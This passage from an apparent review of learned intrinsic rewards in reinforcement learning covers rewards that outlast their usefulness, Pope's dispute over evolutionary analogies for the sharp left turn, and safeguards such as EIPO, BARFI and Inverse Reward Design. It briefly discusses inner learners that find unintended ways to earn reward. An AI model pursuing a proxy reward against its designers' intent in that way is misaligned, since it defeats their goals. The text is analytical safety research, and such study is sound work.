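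A level that is too high can make agents avoid the food. In the larger world, eating moves the agent elsewhere, and each visit to an empty square lowers that square's value. To study this, Dubey and colleagues always returned the agent to its starting area after it ate. The more it ate, the more often it revisited that area and the lower the area's value fell, until the agent began to avoid the food because eating led back there. In a four-square version with the level deliberately set too high, the agent's policy was right after 20 steps, wrong after 60 and 80, and right again after 100.

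The reward caused this harm only by misleading the agents while they were learning. The agents treated their task as endless, so the constant aspiration level did not change how the reward ranked policies. A designer who checked which policy was best under the reward would therefore have found nothing wrong.

The same level can also become unsuitable as the agent learns. In the version with the fixed starting area, lowering it by 10% halfway through the agent's life raised the average total from 132 to 145. Dubey and colleagues say this also worked better than adding habituation, but they report identical averages for the two.

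Simpler experiments compared sudden change with constant change. The agent repeatedly chose among ten options with noisy payoffs. When the payoffs were shuffled once, halfway through life, agents with a fixed aspiration level earned 4,561 on average, against 4,191 for agents with the designer's reward. When the payoffs drifted constantly, agents with the fixed level earned 30,880, slightly less than the 32,220 earned with the designer's reward, and agents with a steadily rising level earned the most, 34,609. The fixed level's 4% disadvantage is small compared with the variation between lives, which had a standard deviation of about 10,000. The rising schedule also came from a search in that same environment, so it isn't a general solution to change.

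### If the extrinsic reward or the outer loop remains

An agent that still receives the extrinsic reward has some protection. Let $\pi^{*}$ be the policy with the highest extrinsic return, and let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy for the sum $r^{ex}+\lambda r^{in}$. Since $\hat\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi^{*}$ on the sum,

$$J^{ex}(\pi^{*})-J^{ex}(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\lambda\big[J^{in}(\hat\pi)-J^{in}(\pi^{*})\big]\;\le\;\frac{2\lambda}{1-\gamma}$$

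if the intrinsic reward always lies between −1 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, LIRPG's smallest Atari weight, 0.003, limits the loss to 0.6. The largest, 0.05, limits it to 10. That is a useful limit if the agent can score on every step, since its return could then reach 100. But an agent that scores one point every 100 steps has a return of at most about 1.6, so a limit of 10 guarantees nothing. The formula also assumes that the agent finds the best policy for the sum, and a real learner may lose more.

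The outer loop can also keep running, as it does in LIRPG, but it may react slowly. In the two-action example, the learned bonus on the first action levelled off at about 0.40. Suppose the policy chooses the first action 99% of the time when the designer's reward switches to the second. A policy trained on the sum of the bonus and the designer's reward then gets 0.40 for the first action and 1 for the second, so it gradually switches. Training on the bonus alone keeps favouring the first action until the outer loop removes the bonus. At this point each outer update lowers the bonus by only about 0.0001, so removing it would take more than 4,000 updates. In practice it would take even longer, because the policy becomes more certain in the meantime.

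Continued correction also works only if the designer can measure extrinsic reward in the new conditions. An outer loop that runs in a simulator gets no information about changes in the real task.

### The dispute over human evolution

Human tastes are a well-known example of rewards that have outlasted their usefulness. A liking for sugar presumably helped people when food was scarce, but it persists where sugar is plentiful and overeating is the greater danger. People also enjoy sex when contraception prevents it from leading to reproduction. These cases fit Hubinger and colleagues' account of evolution as a base optimiser. Dubey and colleagues suggest that habituation and comparison may now drive overconsumption, though they warn against generalising from their simulations.

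Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues against using evolution to predict how AI systems will develop. He is responding to the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly improve across many areas while the methods that keep the systems aligned stop working. Supporters of this prediction point out that humans rapidly outgrew what evolution had prepared them for.

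Pope attributes that history to the unusual way evolution divides learning between genes and individual brains. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years. Evolution then adjusts the genes slightly, and what the individual learned is lost when it dies. Progress sped up enormously once culture let each generation pass on some of its knowledge. Pope argues that AI developers have no such waste to eliminate, because they put most of their computation into one large training run instead of many short-lived learners.

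Pope also disputes the usual view that evolution trained humans in an ancestral environment and then deployed them in a modern one. He argues that people learn throughout their lives, so modern humans are new learners trained in a new environment. On his view, their behaviour is therefore poor evidence about how an AI system will act in situations unlike its training.

This objection is strong against using evolution to explain the CoinRun agents, which had finished training before the coin moved, but weaker against using evolution as a model of reward search. In the experiments of Niekum and Zheng's team, each agent starts untrained, learns from an inherited reward function, and is then discarded. If the environment changes, new agents learn from a reward function that predates the change, just as Pope says modern humans do. He himself calls the mismatch between human values and genetic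 fitness an easily predicted consequence of learning on two levels.

These systems differ greatly from evolution in scale. Pope says that to repeat evolution's result, a developer would have to give the inner learner billions of times more optimisation than the outer one, leave the designer's values out of its objective, and let it run unsupervised. A Hungry-Thirsty agent learns for 75,000 steps before the search scores it, and LIRPG updates the reward after every policy update, so their inner learners have far less opportunity to find unintended ways of earning their reward.

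Pope also expects developers to avoid such lopsided training because it is inefficient. He cites MAML, which used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop until later researchers matched its performance with almost no inner-loop computation. His expectation may hold for very large models, but people search over complete training runs where simulation takes little computation. Eureka, for example, trains 16 policies before revising its reward.

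Whatever the reason human abilities grew so quickly, human tastes are still an example of rewards that evolution selected but that no longer fully match what it selected for. We can't tell from one example how often this happens, though. And unlike evolution, a designer can read the reward function, test it in conditions that have not yet arisen, or replace it.

### Reducing the intrinsic weight

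The simplest safeguard is to reduce the intrinsic reward's weight during training. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, tested this on 61 Atari games with a bonus for unfamiliar screens. Agents given the bonus at a fixed weight had a 49% chance of beating agents trained on the game score alone. The bonus helped greatly in games where points are hard to find, such as Montezuma's Revenge, but hurt performance in others, such as James Bond.

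Reducing the weight steadily over training worked better than keeping it fixed. This requires almost no extra computation, but the designer has to choose the schedule before knowing when the agent will need to explore. If conditions change after the weight has fallen, the agent gets little help finding a new strategy. The formula that Alet and colleagues found by search has the same limitation, since it shifts from curiosity to extrinsic reward over the agent's lifetime.

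### Constraining the agent's extrinsic return

Chen and colleagues propose a method, EIPO, that sets the balance during training. In principle it solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J^{ex+in}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J^{ex}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J^{ex}(\pi')$$

EIPO lets the agent pursue the intrinsic reward only in ways that do not reduce its extrinsic return. Nobody knows the highest possible extrinsic return in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the extrinsic reward alone and compares the main policy with it. The main policy trains on $(1+\alpha)\,r^{ex}+r^{in}$. EIPO raises $\alpha$ if the main policy earns less extrinsic reward than the second policy and lowers $\alpha$ if it earns more.

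In a small test world, randomly moving dots in a corridor attract an agent with a novelty bonus, while the goal is at the other end of the map. Agents with a fixed bonus often stayed with the dots. EIPO first lowered $\alpha$, which encouraged exploration, then raised it after the agent found the goal.

On Atari, EIPO had a 65% chance of beating agents trained on the game score alone, and a 59% chance of beating agents whose weight on the novelty bonus fell steadily. In most games $\alpha$ rose over training, but in some it fell, which no schedule of steady reduction could have matched. In the games where the novelty bonus had helped most, EIPO kept the benefit.

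The method needs a second policy, and each policy learns partly from the other's experience, so the two have to stay similar. The second policy also sets the standard for the constraint, which therefore cannot detect a better strategy if neither policy has found one since conditions changed. Chen and colleagues tested novelty bonuses, not learned rewards, though the method does not depend on where the intrinsic reward comes from. Preliminary results with a different bonus were less consistent.

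### Correcting a poor reward with a new outer loop

Gupta and colleagues start from an extra reward that may be good or bad, and let an outer loop decide how far to trust it in each state. Their method, BARFI, trains the policy on

$$r_\phi(s,a)=\phi_1(s,a)+\phi_2(s)\,r^{ex}(s,a)+\phi_3(s)\,r^{aux}(s,a)$$

where $r^{aux}$ is the extra reward. The outer loop adjusts all three functions to raise extrinsic return, and can set $\phi_3$ to zero or make it negative. It also adjusts the agent's discount factor, with a penalty for high values. An agent with a low discount factor can do well only if the reward quickly indicates which actions are good, so the penalty favours rewards that do.

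BARFI waits until the policy has roughly settled. At that point the policy's average update $\Delta$ is zero. If the reward changes slightly, the policy has to move to where $\Delta$ is zero again, which gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\phi}=-\Big(\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\phi}$$

The outer loop multiplies this by the extrinsic policy gradient to compute how to change the reward. The calculation does not require storing every update, as a meta-gradient through many separate updates would.

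The table compares BARFI with simply adding the extra reward. In CartPole, the extra reward favoured the actions of either a good policy or a bad one. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the extra reward favoured either a good policy or high speed. High speed is only partly useful in this task.

| Task and extra reward | Simple sum | BARFI |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole, good policy | 498.9 | 487.2 |
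| CartPole, bad policy | 9.0 | 475.5 |
| MountainCar, good policy | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| MountainCar, high speed | 0.63 | 0.90 |

BARFI lost a little performance when the extra reward was good and avoided severe failure when it was bad. In a grid world with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a misleading reward of 50 for entering the central square, it learned to penalise entering that square, which stopped the agent from circling around it.

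An old internal reward could serve as $r^{aux}$ after conditions change. The new outer loop would then start from the result of the earlier search and could override it. But Gupta and colleagues tested rewards that were bad from the start, not ones that became bad later. BARFI also begins by training on the simple sum, so an agent may follow the misleading reward for a while before any correction.

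### Searching again

A full new search can replace the whole reward function, including parts that reweighting could not repair, but it is the most demanding remedy. Before starting one, a designer could use Muslimani and colleagues' score to check the old reward against a person's rankings of behaviours in the new environment. They warn that the score can mislead if the rankings don't reflect what the person believes. Because an internal reward need not match the designer's, a low score would only be a reason to run further tests.

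A new search should include environments where the old reward fails, and these can be hard to guess. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) automates the choice of environments to show a designer who is revising a reward. Starting from six random environments, the method led a simulated designer to better rewards than choosing environments at random or by apparent difficulty. In one useful case, a self-driving car crashed on a nearly empty road that looked easy, with only two other cars.

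### Acting cautiously without an extrinsic signal

Reweighting, constraints and new searches all need some measure of extrinsic return in the new conditions. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an approach for an agent that has only its old reward. The agent treats the reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training environments, and infers which other objectives also fit that evidence. When those objectives assign different values to a new situation, the agent plans to avoid the risk.

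*Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of a robot whose reward depends on a program that classifies terrain. The designer never considered lava, so the classifier's output for lava is arbitrary, and the robot may drive into it. A cautious robot would recognise that its reward carries no information about lava and go around, but it would also avoid unfamiliar terrain that was safe.

The inference relies on the designer having chosen a reward that produces the right behaviour in training. A reward function found by an outer loop is evidence only that it helped a particular learner. An agent that took the foraging reward to describe its designer's wishes would conclude that the designer cared more about variety than about food. To draw the right conclusion, it would also need to know what kind of learner the search had used and how that learner was limited.
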